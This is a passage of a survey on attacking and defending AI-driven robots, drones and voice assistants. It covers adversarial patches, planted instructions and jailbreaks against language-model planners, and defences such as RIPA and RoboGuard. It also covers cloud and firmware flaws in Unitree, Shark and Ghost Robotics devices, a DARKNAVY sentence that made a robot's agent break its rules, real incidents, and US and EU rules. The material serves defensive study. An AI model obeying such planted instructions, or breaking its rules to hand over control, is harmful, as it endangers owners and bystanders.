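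*AD²* (2026) applies the same principle by training a detector to compare overlapping views from several cameras as well as successive frames. That should help if an attacker alters one camera's image, but a printed pattern may look consistent across all the cameras. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that makes the vehicle's detected position shift smoothly as the viewing angle changes. In simulation, this caused a car to brake unnecessarily. The paper concludes that consistency checks reduce this weakness but don't remove it.

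A sensor that measures distance directly would be a better check on a following drone, because the umbrella changes the size of the box but not the real distance. The attacker would then have to spoof that sensor too, which is possible but requires more equipment.

### Filtering commands

Robots that plan with a language model can check text before the model acts on it. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a filter for a simulated wheeled robot that reads labels and listens to speech. The filter uses fixed rules to flag suspicious phrases and commands that name two destinations. It blocks the two-destination commands immediately and sends other suspicious text to a second language model for a decision.

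Without the filter, planted instructions succeeded 83.5% of the time, averaged across five models. With the filter, no known planted instruction succeeded, and it accepted all 20 ordinary commands. Twenty commands are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and these were unusually simple. Each named a single destination, whereas a request to carry a cup from the kitchen to the bedroom names two places.

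Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised instructions, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts succeeded. The 10.2% average understates the risk, because one instruction succeeded all 30 times and another 28 times. An attacker who could test all 19 would use one of those two. Neither instruction matched any of the fixed rules, so the second language model never examined either one.

False obstacle data succeeded in all 90 attempts on the one model tested. The filter inspected only text from labels and speech, while the distance readings reached the planner by another route. The attacker could make the robot stop by reporting obstacles on most sides, even though the path ahead was clear.

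This attack needs access to the robot's internal network. As Dorzhiev acknowledges, someone with that access could usually send commands straight to the motors. False readings are harder to notice, because the robot's records show it responding sensibly to an obstacle. Authenticating the robot's internal messages would prevent this version of the attack.

### Judging whether a sign is relevant

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of removing every instruction from an image. Their image-editing assistant then followed none of the misleading instructions, but it also missed every helpful one, such as a notice forbidding changes to the picture.

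Their alternative makes three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image, the second assesses whether they are relevant and legitimate given the user's task, and the third plans the action. The plan follows the user's request if a sign is classified as misleading, but follows the sign instead if it is classified as helpful.

Across image editing and simulated household tasks, misleading text succeeded 2.46% of the time on average. Most of the seven models followed more than 95% of the helpful text. In one set of tests, the share of helpful instructions that GPT-5 followed rose from 3.7% to 97%, but DeepSeek-VL reached only 38%. The method also chose a safe roof in a single reconstructed example of the drone-landing attack.

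Chang and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but didn't test signs designed to deceive the judge. They argue that an attacker would have to get past both the reading step and the judging step. A sign can get past both if it is read correctly and looks like a legitimate warning. Since the planner then ignores the user's request, one wrong judgement gives the sign full control. The rule suggested earlier, that words may make a robot more cautious but never less, would limit the damage.

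Judging what a sign means offers little protection when the attack doesn't depend on readable words. Noise computed with knowledge of the planning model still succeeded 34 to 56% of the time, far more often than it did after JPEG compression.

### Enforcing rules on a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which checks the plan instead of the request. PROTEA, described earlier, also checks plans, but it uses a language model to judge them, while RoboGuard uses one only to write the rules.

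The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming people. A trusted language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of its surroundings, but never the user's request. It turns the general rules into precise ones, such as "never enter region 2" when someone is standing there. Conventional software then checks every step of the plan and, if any step breaks a rule, replaces the plan with a safe one.

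In simulation, the strongest jailbreak made the unprotected robot accept a harmful plan 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Attackers who could query the protected system succeeded 2.5% of the time, or 5.2% when they could also see its map and rules. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate from 100% to 0% across 35 harmful requests, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks.

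These are among the best results for any defence in this section, because the tests included informed attackers and their success rate stayed low. However, each adaptive attack used only 15 queries, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

The conventional software provably enforces whatever rules it receives, so failures come from missing or unsuitable rules. For example, the trusted model sometimes failed to treat a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

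The map must also be accurate. If a patch or false sensor reading hides a person from the map, nothing in the map would lead the trusted model to forbid the robot from going there. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs separate protection for perception.

### Limiting speed, force and permission

Caps on speed and force can work even when every model has failed, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. The energy of a collision is ½*mv*², so a 250-gram drone carries about 3.1 joules at 5 metres a second but only 0.5 at 2 metres a second. The lower speed also cuts its stopping distance from 2.5 metres to 0.4, assuming it can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

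A cap on speed or force works against an adaptive attacker only if the attacker can't change it or fake the measurement it relies on. A limit on motor current is therefore more dependable than a speed limit based on satellite positioning. The attacker can still do anything the cap allows, such as flying a slow drone within range of a net gun or making a weak robot arm throw away someone's medicine. Caps also reduce performance, since a drone limited to 2 metres a second can't follow a cyclist.

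Human confirmation suits rare and serious actions, such as unlocking a door. A person can't confirm every movement of a robot arm that makes ten small ones a second, and people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them. Confirmation also fails if the attacker controls what the person thinks they are approving, as in the second Gemini attack. Software outside the language model should therefore display the exact action and require a response that can't be mistaken for ordinary conversation.

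### How a small error rate becomes a nuisance

A check that is wrong once in 1,000 times sounds reliable. If it runs every second, it makes 3,600 decisions an hour and raises 3.6 false alarms. On a 30-minute flight, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,800 = 83%

if the errors are independent. Suppose an attacker targets one flight in 10,000 and the check always catches the attack. About 8,300 flights would then have a false alarm for every one with a real attack, and pilots would soon learn to ignore the warning. At one check a second, the rates measured during normal tracking would produce about 25 false alarms an hour for PercepGuard and 133 for VOGUES.

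If errors are independent, requiring three alarms in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to one in a billion, or roughly one every 278,000 hours. But real errors often have a lasting cause, such as an open umbrella, which can trigger the check for as long as it stays in view. Waiting for three alarms also gives the attack time to work. In three seconds, a drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 15 metres, more than the 12 metres from which the DJI Mini 4 Pro started in the umbrella tests.

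### What a drone can do after an alarm

When a check raises an alarm, a wheeled robot can often stop, but a drone has to keep flying or land. The drone's safest response depends on which sensor or model the alarm concerns, because it should rely on the others.

If the tracker seems wrong, the drone can stop following and hover. The umbrella doesn't affect satellite navigation or the IMU, so hovering should be safe as long as the drone stops far enough away. This makes an early alarm valuable even if it is sometimes wrong.

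If a drone's satellite position seems wrong, returning home could take it wherever the attacker wants, and trying to hover could make it drift. A downward camera can hold it in place over textured ground in good light, but only until the battery runs out. Landing straight down avoids relying on the false position, though the drone may be above water, traffic or the attacker.

A false gyroscope reading leaves a drone the fewest options, because it needs to know its rotation to stay upright. It can switch to a spare gyroscope of a different model if it has one. Handing control to the pilot doesn't solve this, because the flight controller still uses the gyroscope to carry out the pilot's commands.

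Attackers can also exploit any automatic response by triggering it on purpose. If a drone lands whenever its check raises an alarm, an attacker can bring it down by causing a false alarm, just as a false warning can stop a household robot. This would be harder if the drone hovered first and landed only when its battery ran low or another sensor confirmed the problem, but an attacker could still stop it from doing its job.

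## Software and cloud flaws that give control without deceiving the model

Most drones, robots and voice assistants take commands from a phone app or a server. If a device doesn't check who sent a command, an attacker can control it by sending one, without needing a patch, a sign or a false gyroscope reading. The defences in the previous section offer little protection because an attacker who controls the robot's computer can switch most of them off, though a current limit built into the motor hardware would still work.

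Before carrying out a command, a device should check who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender may control this particular device (authorisation). A hotel where any guest's key card opened every room would have authentication but not authorisation. Encryption can't replace either check if every customer has the same encryption key.

### Taking over a humanoid from Bluetooth range

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells robot dogs and humanoids. Owners can connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that an attacker could hide commands in these settings that the robot would run. The US government's record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), attributes it to firmware shared by the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

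In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) assessed the G1 and found that the robots all encrypted their Bluetooth messages with the same key. Anyone who knew that key could take full control of any affected robot within Bluetooth range.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a new way to take over the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells separately from the standard G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the robot accepted a first Bluetooth message from a stranger without pairing. The attacker then needed that robot's key material. Unitree's cloud service supplied it to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup software, where a memory error gave full control of the computer that runs the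 robot's movement.

Laflamme also found a route through the local network. It begins with a service on the robot that accepts control messages without a login, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker using the Bluetooth route now needs an account linked to the target robot, or must get the robot's key another way. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) still describes this attack as needing no credentials, which overstates the current risk. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware on 1 September that should block the whole chain, but Laflamme hasn't tested it.

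### Whether an attack could spread between robots

Makris and Finisterre warned that a hijacked robot could search for others nearby and take them over. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes their prediction of a network of hijacked robots that grows without anyone's help. Laflamme made a similar claim about the 2026 attack and tested it on two G1 robots in one room.

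That test shows that the attack can pass from one robot to another. It would keep spreading only if each robot it took over infected more than one other, on average. Because Bluetooth has a short range, this seems plausible in a laboratory or warehouse full of Unitree robots but not among scattered owners.

The 2026 attack had to get each new robot's key from Unitree's cloud service, so the company could stop it centrally. Laflamme confirms that the July fix breaks the version he demonstrated. The 2025 attack needed only the shared key, so Unitree couldn't have stopped it from spreading by changing a server.

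### What the G1 sends to outside servers

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also examined what the G1 transmits when nobody is attacking it. In ten minutes of recorded traffic, it sent a status message to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Each message held about 4.6 kilobytes of data on the battery, joints, orientation and running software.

The researchers saw sound, video and depth data passing between programs inside the robot, along with software that could stream video to a cloud service. They acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that any of this data left the robot, so the evidence for the paper's description of it as a "covert surveillance node" in the abstract is incomplete.

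The researchers measured about 1.03 megabits a second on the main connection. At that rate, it would carry 39 megabytes in 300 seconds, more than 8,000 times the size of one status message, and their figures don't explain the gap. The measured rate may have been a brief peak, or the connection may have carried data that the researchers didn't decode. A megabit a second is enough for speech and low-quality video.

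Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They credit it with having no secret keys written into its software, although the shared keys are written into it. They also compare the G1 with an "industry average" without naming the other robots, so the comparison is poor evidence about the G1 or the industry.

### One certificate for many vacuum cleaners

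A flaw in a cloud service can expose robots far from the attacker. Each Shark robot vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud, through which it receives commands. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from a vacuum he had bought and found that it also let him send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region. The cloud checked that the certificate was genuine but didn't restrict it to one machine.

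He tested this only on his own vacuums. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he ran commands with full privileges on a second model and watched its live camera feed. The vacuums also stored maps of the home and an unencrypted Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the command feature. Those replies suggest how many vacuums an attacker could have reached, but he did not take over any of them.

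CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* notes that another vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, so a later change in how Shark set up its devices may have introduced the flaw.

The researcher reported the flaw to SharkNinja, the manufacturer, on 1 March 2026 and published it on 13 July, after 134 days without a fix. By his account, the company fixed it a week later. SharkNinja has confirmed that it "completely addressed" the problem. Owners didn't have to install anything, because the fix changed permissions in the cloud.

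Other companies have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware mentions a flaw that exposed camera feeds, sound and floor plans from about 6,700 DJI vacuums in February 2026. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from apparently all of the company's active robots. Someone who wants to spy on homes has little reason to attack a speech recogniser if a badly configured server holds the conversations.

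### Locking out a robot dog's operator

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. The most direct flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop without logging in.

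An attacker with a modified app can also join the operator's session unnoticed. The third flaw lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. This removes human supervision, often the last protection against a misbehaving robot, without interfering with the model.

An attacker must first get onto the robot's network, which may not be hard. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes an earlier version whose app contained the robot's Wi-Fi credentials. That version also accepted commands that imitated the operator's, including over a mobile phone network. The two advisories were published nine months apart, and neither lists a fix.

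### One sentence that led to full control

An attacker can do more by combining a deceived model with a software flaw than by using either alone. In December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao of the security company DARKNAVY demonstrated this on a Unitree humanoid robot at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The robot had a language-model agent that took spoken and typed requests. According to CCC, one sentence made the agent break its rules and give the researchers full control of the robot's computer.

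This attack works only if the agent accepts the sentence and the software around it runs the agent's output as commands with full privileges. If the agent could only choose from a fixed list of movements, the same sentence could at worst trigger one of those movements. Better training might make the agent less likely to accept the sentence, but removing the privileges would limit the damage even when the training failed.

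The researchers then also exploited a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, which extended the attack from a robot within earshot to robots anywhere on the internet. They could watch through the robots' cameras and use their speakers. The talk's abstract claims control of any internet-connected Unitree robot, but the summary CCC published with the recording claims it only for the G1, which is the safer claim to rely on.

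They also unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on its consumer models. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a disabled movement as a safety limit if only software prevents it and an intruder can change that software.

### When an attacker would still target the model

Software attacks usually give more control over more devices than attacks on models do:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Devices within reach | Result | Remedy |
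|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella against a DJI Mini 4 Pro | A printed pattern in the drone's view | One drone | Distance halved in 3 of 10 flights | None published |
| Printed patch against an OpenVLA arm | The model's internals and a place in the camera's view | One workspace | Failures rose from 28% to 88% on one task | Retraining, which helps only partly |
| Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU | Bluetooth range and, until July 2026, any Unitree account | Robots nearby | Full control, with spread tested on two robots | A check in the cloud |
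| Shark certificate | The certificate from one vacuum | Vacuums across a cloud region | Full control of the researcher's own vacuums | Tighter cloud permissions |

A software attack also doesn't depend on lighting, viewing angle or background noise. A distant attacker who wants camera feeds or control of many robots has little reason to compute an adversarial patch while flaws like Shark's exist.

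A software attack requires a flaw in a particular product, and the manufacturer can sometimes remove that flaw from every device in a day. A drone with a well-protected radio link still depends on its camera, and a person it is following can try to deceive it by opening an umbrella, without knowing anything about its network. Attacks on models should therefore matter more as manufacturers fix the simpler flaws.

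Fixing these flaws can take several attempts. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes an attack on the Unitree Go2, the robot dog from the Black Hat demonstration. The robot ran programs that arrived over its internal messaging system without checking who had sent them. When Unitree asked Laflamme to try newer firmware, the attack failed because the firmware had hidden the message channels that the attack used. The vulnerable code was still there, and Laflamme and a colleague reached it the same day by altering the action programs stored in the phone app.

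Unitree released patches in February 2026 and began vetting the programs that users share. Laflamme expects the messaging flaw to remain in the EDU version of the Go2, presumably because people buy that version to program it themselves. He praises the company's response. During his disclosure, Unitree opened an official channel for reporting flaws.

An intruder who controls a robot's computer can stop the motors or send simple movement commands, but may not know how to make the robot pick up an object, which takes a long series of precise commands. The easiest way to produce those commands may be to give the robot's own model an ordinary instruction. An intruder who wants to stay hidden could instead feed the model false data, as in Dorzhiev's test with false obstacles.

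### What a count of published flaws leaves out

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in the first analysis of the database, 897 of 1,134 records described flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that require touching the hardware.

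The database has 255 records specific to robots. In 167 of them (65.5%), the attacker can attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.

These two figures don't show how many flaws are both open to strangers and unfixed. There are 128 records without a confirmed fix, so the overlap could be anywhere from 40 to 128. Some of those 128 may have unconfirmed fixes. Part of the gap between 49.8% and 90% may exist because AI software is often open source, which lets anyone inspect a repair, while a robot's firmware usually isn't.

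The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws (31.8%) could have serious physical effects. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) argues that robot flaws deserve special attention because they can injure someone, whereas a flaw in a website leaks data. That is true of a humanoid or a Vision 60, but with a robot vacuum, spying through the camera is probably a bigger worry than injury.

The figure of 81 is the group's own assessment, not a count of injuries or attacks. According to the group's page on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, its organisers are the researchers behind a laboratory at VicOne, which sells robot security and helped build the database. Their interest in the subject doesn't make the figures wrong, but the judgement about physical harm would be more convincing from someone without it.

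A larger count may only mean that more people have looked. In 2017, IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in one project covering just over a dozen robots, about a fifth as many flaws as the new database lists for all robots. Even a badly designed robot has no records if nobody has examined it. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) argued that the databases then available held too little information about robot flaws and gave a biased picture of them.

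A count of records also doesn't reflect how many devices are in use. Three entries for the Vision 60 would count three times as much as one for Shark, even though the Shark flaw may have exposed hundreds of thousands of homes.

Vulnerability databases list a flaw once someone publishes it, whether or not anyone has used it. INCIBE marks all six Vision 60 flaws as not exploited, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. This is mildly reassuring at best, because if a robot doesn't check who is giving it orders, its records may not distinguish an intruder's commands from its owner's.

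## What has happened to devices in use, and how governments have responded

Two kinds of attack have clearly affected people who never agreed to a test: interference with satellite navigation, mostly in war, and break-ins to household robots through ordinary software. Public reports of learned models being deceived seem to cover only researchers' tests and a few accidents. In the table, "hostile use" means an attack on an unwilling target, and "accident" means that a similar weakness caused trouble without anyone intending an attack.

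| Method | Hostile use | Accidents | Researchers' tests on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Widespread in war | Interference with civilian flights near war zones | DJI and Autel drones |
| Ordinary speech from a loudspeaker | An advertiser's stunt in 2017 | Television broadcasts | Many assistants |
| Ultrasound or laser light aimed at microphones | None known | None known | Phones and smart speakers |
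| Sound aimed at gyroscopes | None known | None known | Mostly at very close range |
| Adversarial audio | None known | None known | Commercial recognisers and voice agents |
| Adversarial patches | None known | None known | Three consumer drones |
| Instructions planted for assistants or robots | None known | None known | Gemini and the Unitree Go2 |
| Backdoors in robot models | None known | None known | Research models only |
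| Software and cloud flaws | Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 | An owner who reached strangers' DJI vacuums | Unitree robots and Shark vacuums |

For some of these methods, the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened, because an attack may not be recognized. An army would notice losing hundreds of drones to jamming, but a speaker that obeys an inaudible command, or a drone that flies too close to someone, looks faulty rather than attacked, and few owners would investigate.

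### Satellite navigation in Ukraine and near other borders

Both sides in Ukraine jam and spoof satellite signals. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They described Russian electronic warfare as a major cause, but their figure covers losses from all causes.

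Ukraine says it also spoofs the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at its cities, sending some back towards Russia or Belarus. Its air force reports how many drones disappeared from tracking without hitting anything. These are the military's own figures, and they include cheap decoys without warheads, which would have fallen harmlessly anyway. The monitoring group Belarusian Hajun recorded Russian drones crossing into Belarus in late 2024. This supports the claim that drones went off course, but it doesn't show whether spoofing, jamming or a fault was the cause.

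The interference also affects aircraft far from the fighting. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month in 2024 after GPS interference made two of its aircraft turn back. Flights resumed once the airport had an approach method that didn't need GPS. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus said jamming had sent them off course, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone was diverted or flew where its operators sent it.

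### Guidance by camera, and attempts to defeat it

Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies now fly some drones on a long optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, and equip others with a camera and software that can finish the flight without the pilot. Typically the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software then tracks it through the final approach, much as a consumer drone follows a person. More advanced systems navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, or use a machine learning model to find vehicles without a pilot's help.

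Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her report drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and companies, not a controlled trial. Even if the figure is right, most of the gain may come from no longer needing a radio link, so it is weak evidence of how well the software works against disguised targets.

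The best-known disguise is a layer of car tyres, which Russia began placing on parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024, without giving measurements, that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck several Russian air bases, and Ukraine's video shows tyres on some of the aircraft they hit. But pilots were steering the drones over mobile networks, and Ukraine's security service described the drones' software as a backup for when the signal failed, so the raid doesn't show whether tyres would have confused the software without a pilot.

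The attack also shows why armies' claims need checking. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly 10 of those destroyed.

Evidence from decoys has the same problem. Videos show drones striking inflatable and wooden vehicles, but if a pilot chose the target, the decoy deceived a person. To measure how often decoys fool machine-learning recognition software, an army would have to run the same software on real vehicles, decoys and vehicles under plain covers, and count its errors. The civilian tests of overhead detectors described earlier show why the plain covers are needed. No army seems to have published such a comparison, and an army that had found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

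### Broadcasts that woke voice assistants

In January 2017 a presenter on a San Diego television station repeated a sentence about a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. Viewers told the station that their Echo speakers had then tried to order one. That April, Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with an advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was. Speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the burger's Wikipedia entry. Google blocked the recording within hours, but Burger King released new versions that triggered the speakers again.

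This is the closest the public record comes to a mass attack on voice assistants. It needed no ultrasound or calculated noise, because the speakers responded to anyone who said the wake phrase. Amazon later described a way to keep its own advertisements from waking Echo speakers. It stores an acoustic fingerprint of each advertisement so that an Echo can ignore a match, and its servers look for the same audio arriving from several homes at once. This defence works against a broadcast but not against a recording played in a single home.

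Assistants also wake when nobody has said the wake phrase. Dubois and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played television programmes to smart speakers, which woke by mistake about once an hour on average. This usually has no consequences, but in 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, misheard a family's conversation as a series of commands and sent a recording of it to one of their contacts. Amazon confirmed the incident.

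There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal controlling someone's voice assistant with a hidden command or a cloned voice. Criminals do use cloned voices to defraud people, probably because they can get far more money from a frightened relative than through a smart speaker.

### Household robots that strangers took over

In May 2024 hackers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American homes without needing to deceive the vacuums' navigation or object detectors. Australia's ABC News, which investigated the attacks, reported that hackers shouted racist abuse at a family through a vacuum in Minnesota and used one in Los Angeles to chase a dog. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused on other websites. A four-digit PIN should still have protected the camera, but researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an intruder could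 bypass it.

According to Techlicious, Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to roughly 7,000 other people's DJI Romo vacuums in 24 countries in February 2026. He had built an app to drive his own vacuum with a games controller, and DJI's servers accepted his login token for the others. He reported the flaw and DJI patched it that month. The US government cited the incident five months later when it restricted foreign robots.

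There seems to be no public report of a physical injury caused by an attack on a household or commercial robot. The known harms are loss of privacy and the distress of people who were shouted at through their robot vacuum cleaners.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Date | What it covers | Deception of a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US listing of foreign drones | 22 December 2025 | New models and key components | Not tested |
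| US listing of foreign robots | 28 July 2026 | New ground robots, including vacuums | Not tested |
| US proposal on "military-grade" drones | 21 July 2026, not yet adopted | Foreign models already approved | Not tested |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Most connected products | Possibly, through the risk assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Machines, including industrial robots | Possibly, if it creates a physical hazard |

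The American restrictions work through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC can't approve equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The list used to name companies such as Huawei. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) extended it to whole categories of product, defined by where they are made.

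That notice added every foreign-produced drone, as well as components such as flight controllers, navigation systems and motors. The agencies warned of surveillance, data theft and drones that a manufacturer could disable through a software update. By July 2026, the list published by the FCC (2026) exempted toy drones and individual models that the government had approved. Drones on a Pentagon-vetted list, and those that count as American under federal purchasing rules, are exempt until 1 January 2028.

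The robot listing covers much more than humanoids. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), it defines these robots as machines that move over the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock, and have a sensor, controlling software and a connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. This definition includes many robot vacuums but excludes fixed industrial arms, road vehicles and medical devices.

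Neither listing takes away devices that people already own. Shops can also keep selling models approved before the listing, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

### Why the US rules don't test the model

The robot rule nearly covers learned models, because it defines a robot's software to include model weights, whether they run on the device or on a server. The agencies also warned of attacks that could "manipulate the data and physical operation" of a robot, wording broad enough to include a printed patch. But as Sidley points out, the rule restricts robots based on where their hardware comes from.

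A robot counts as American if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. It doesn't matter who designed the robot or wrote its software. The rule would therefore not cover an American robot running a downloaded model with a backdoor, but a Japanese robot would need an exemption even if it resisted every attack described above.

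The listing could also make some repairs harder. Under FCC rules in force since December 2025, manufacturers can't make the usual changes to approved equipment once it is on the list. Sidley notes that without a waiver, existing robots couldn't have received even a security patch. On the day of the robot listing, the FCC waived this restriction until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers.

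The waiver doesn't cover hardware. Some of the stronger defences against sensor spoofing are hardware, such as a microphone that blocks ultrasound or a second gyroscope of a different design, and a manufacturer would need separate permission to add one to an existing foreign robot. The law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup* that the FCC first granted such a waiver for a robot in October 2026.

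### The "military-grade" proposal

In July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed to stop imports and sales of foreign drones that it had already approved if they met any of seven criteria. These include a take-off weight of 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more, the ability to spray pesticide, thermal cameras, LiDAR, and software for flying in coordinated groups, even for light shows. The proposal would let people keep using drones they had already bought. The law firm Akin Gump notes that a separate proposal from the same month covers approved foreign drones more generally. On 1 December, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the seven-criteria rule as proposed.

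The LiDAR criterion could remove a useful protection, since measuring distance directly is one of the better checks against the umbrella attack. The FCC included LiDAR for its military value, for example in mapping terrain and navigating without GPS.

The Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, counted 3,824 readable public comments and found that 98.6% opposed the rule as written, according to TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'*. People who would lose access to a product are the most likely to comment, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion. The opposition does show that the proposal would affect much more than weapons, since many ordinary drones carry these sensors.

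### Is the country of origin a good guide to security?

The best argument for restricting devices by origin is that a manufacturer can replace a drone's software after inspectors have checked it, and a hostile government could order the manufacturer to do so. Laboratory tests can't rule this out. AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, welcomed the robot listing and called the threat "real and documented", as UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* reports. Some American manufacturers stand to gain from the restriction, but the flaws in Unitree's robots were real.

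However, the rule fits that argument poorly, because the danger lies with whoever controls the updates, while the rule is based on where the parts come from. It names no country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it is widely understood to be aimed at China. Parts from allied countries also count as foreign. According to SAN's *How Roombas got swept up in a ban on importing robots*, the Californian company Matic may need a waiver for its vacuums because most of their components come from abroad.

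Exemptions raise a similar doubt. To get one, a company must commit to moving production to the United States, but MacRumors' *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums, Threatening Future Matter and HomeKit Models* (2026) notes that the process involves no investigation of the company's security practices. Some critics therefore see the policy as protectionist, according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. The government has been open about wanting both security and domestic production, and in its drone determination it calls domestic manufacturing a matter of national security in itself.

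The flaws aren't confined to one country's products either. SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics, whose products had some of the flaws described in the previous section, are both American. DJI and SharkNinja fixed the flaws in their vacuums on their servers, which they could have done wherever the vacuums were built.

Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70% in a year after DJI's listing. The restrictions clearly change what people can buy, but it is not known whether they reduce attacks. Any reduction will be hard to measure because there were few confirmed attacks on consumer devices before the restrictions.

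DJI is fighting a separate Pentagon designation as a Chinese military company. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a fresh review because the government had given no public rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that a judge will now examine the classified evidence for the first time, while DJI remains designated.

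### What the EU asks of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to a product wherever its manufacturer is based. From December 2027, companies will have to assess the security risks of a connected product, sell it without known exploitable flaws, protect it against unauthorised access and supply security updates. Smart-home assistants are among the important products that face stricter checks. These duties would have directly addressed the flaws in the Ecovacs PIN and the DJI servers.

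The Act's reach over learned models is less certain. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include a model's response to adversarial noise. Its preamble mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but in connection with AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. The EU's AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples and poisoned training data, again only for high-risk systems. A follow-me drone or a robot vacuum wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so a manufacturer could argue that a printed umbrella isn't a cyber threat.

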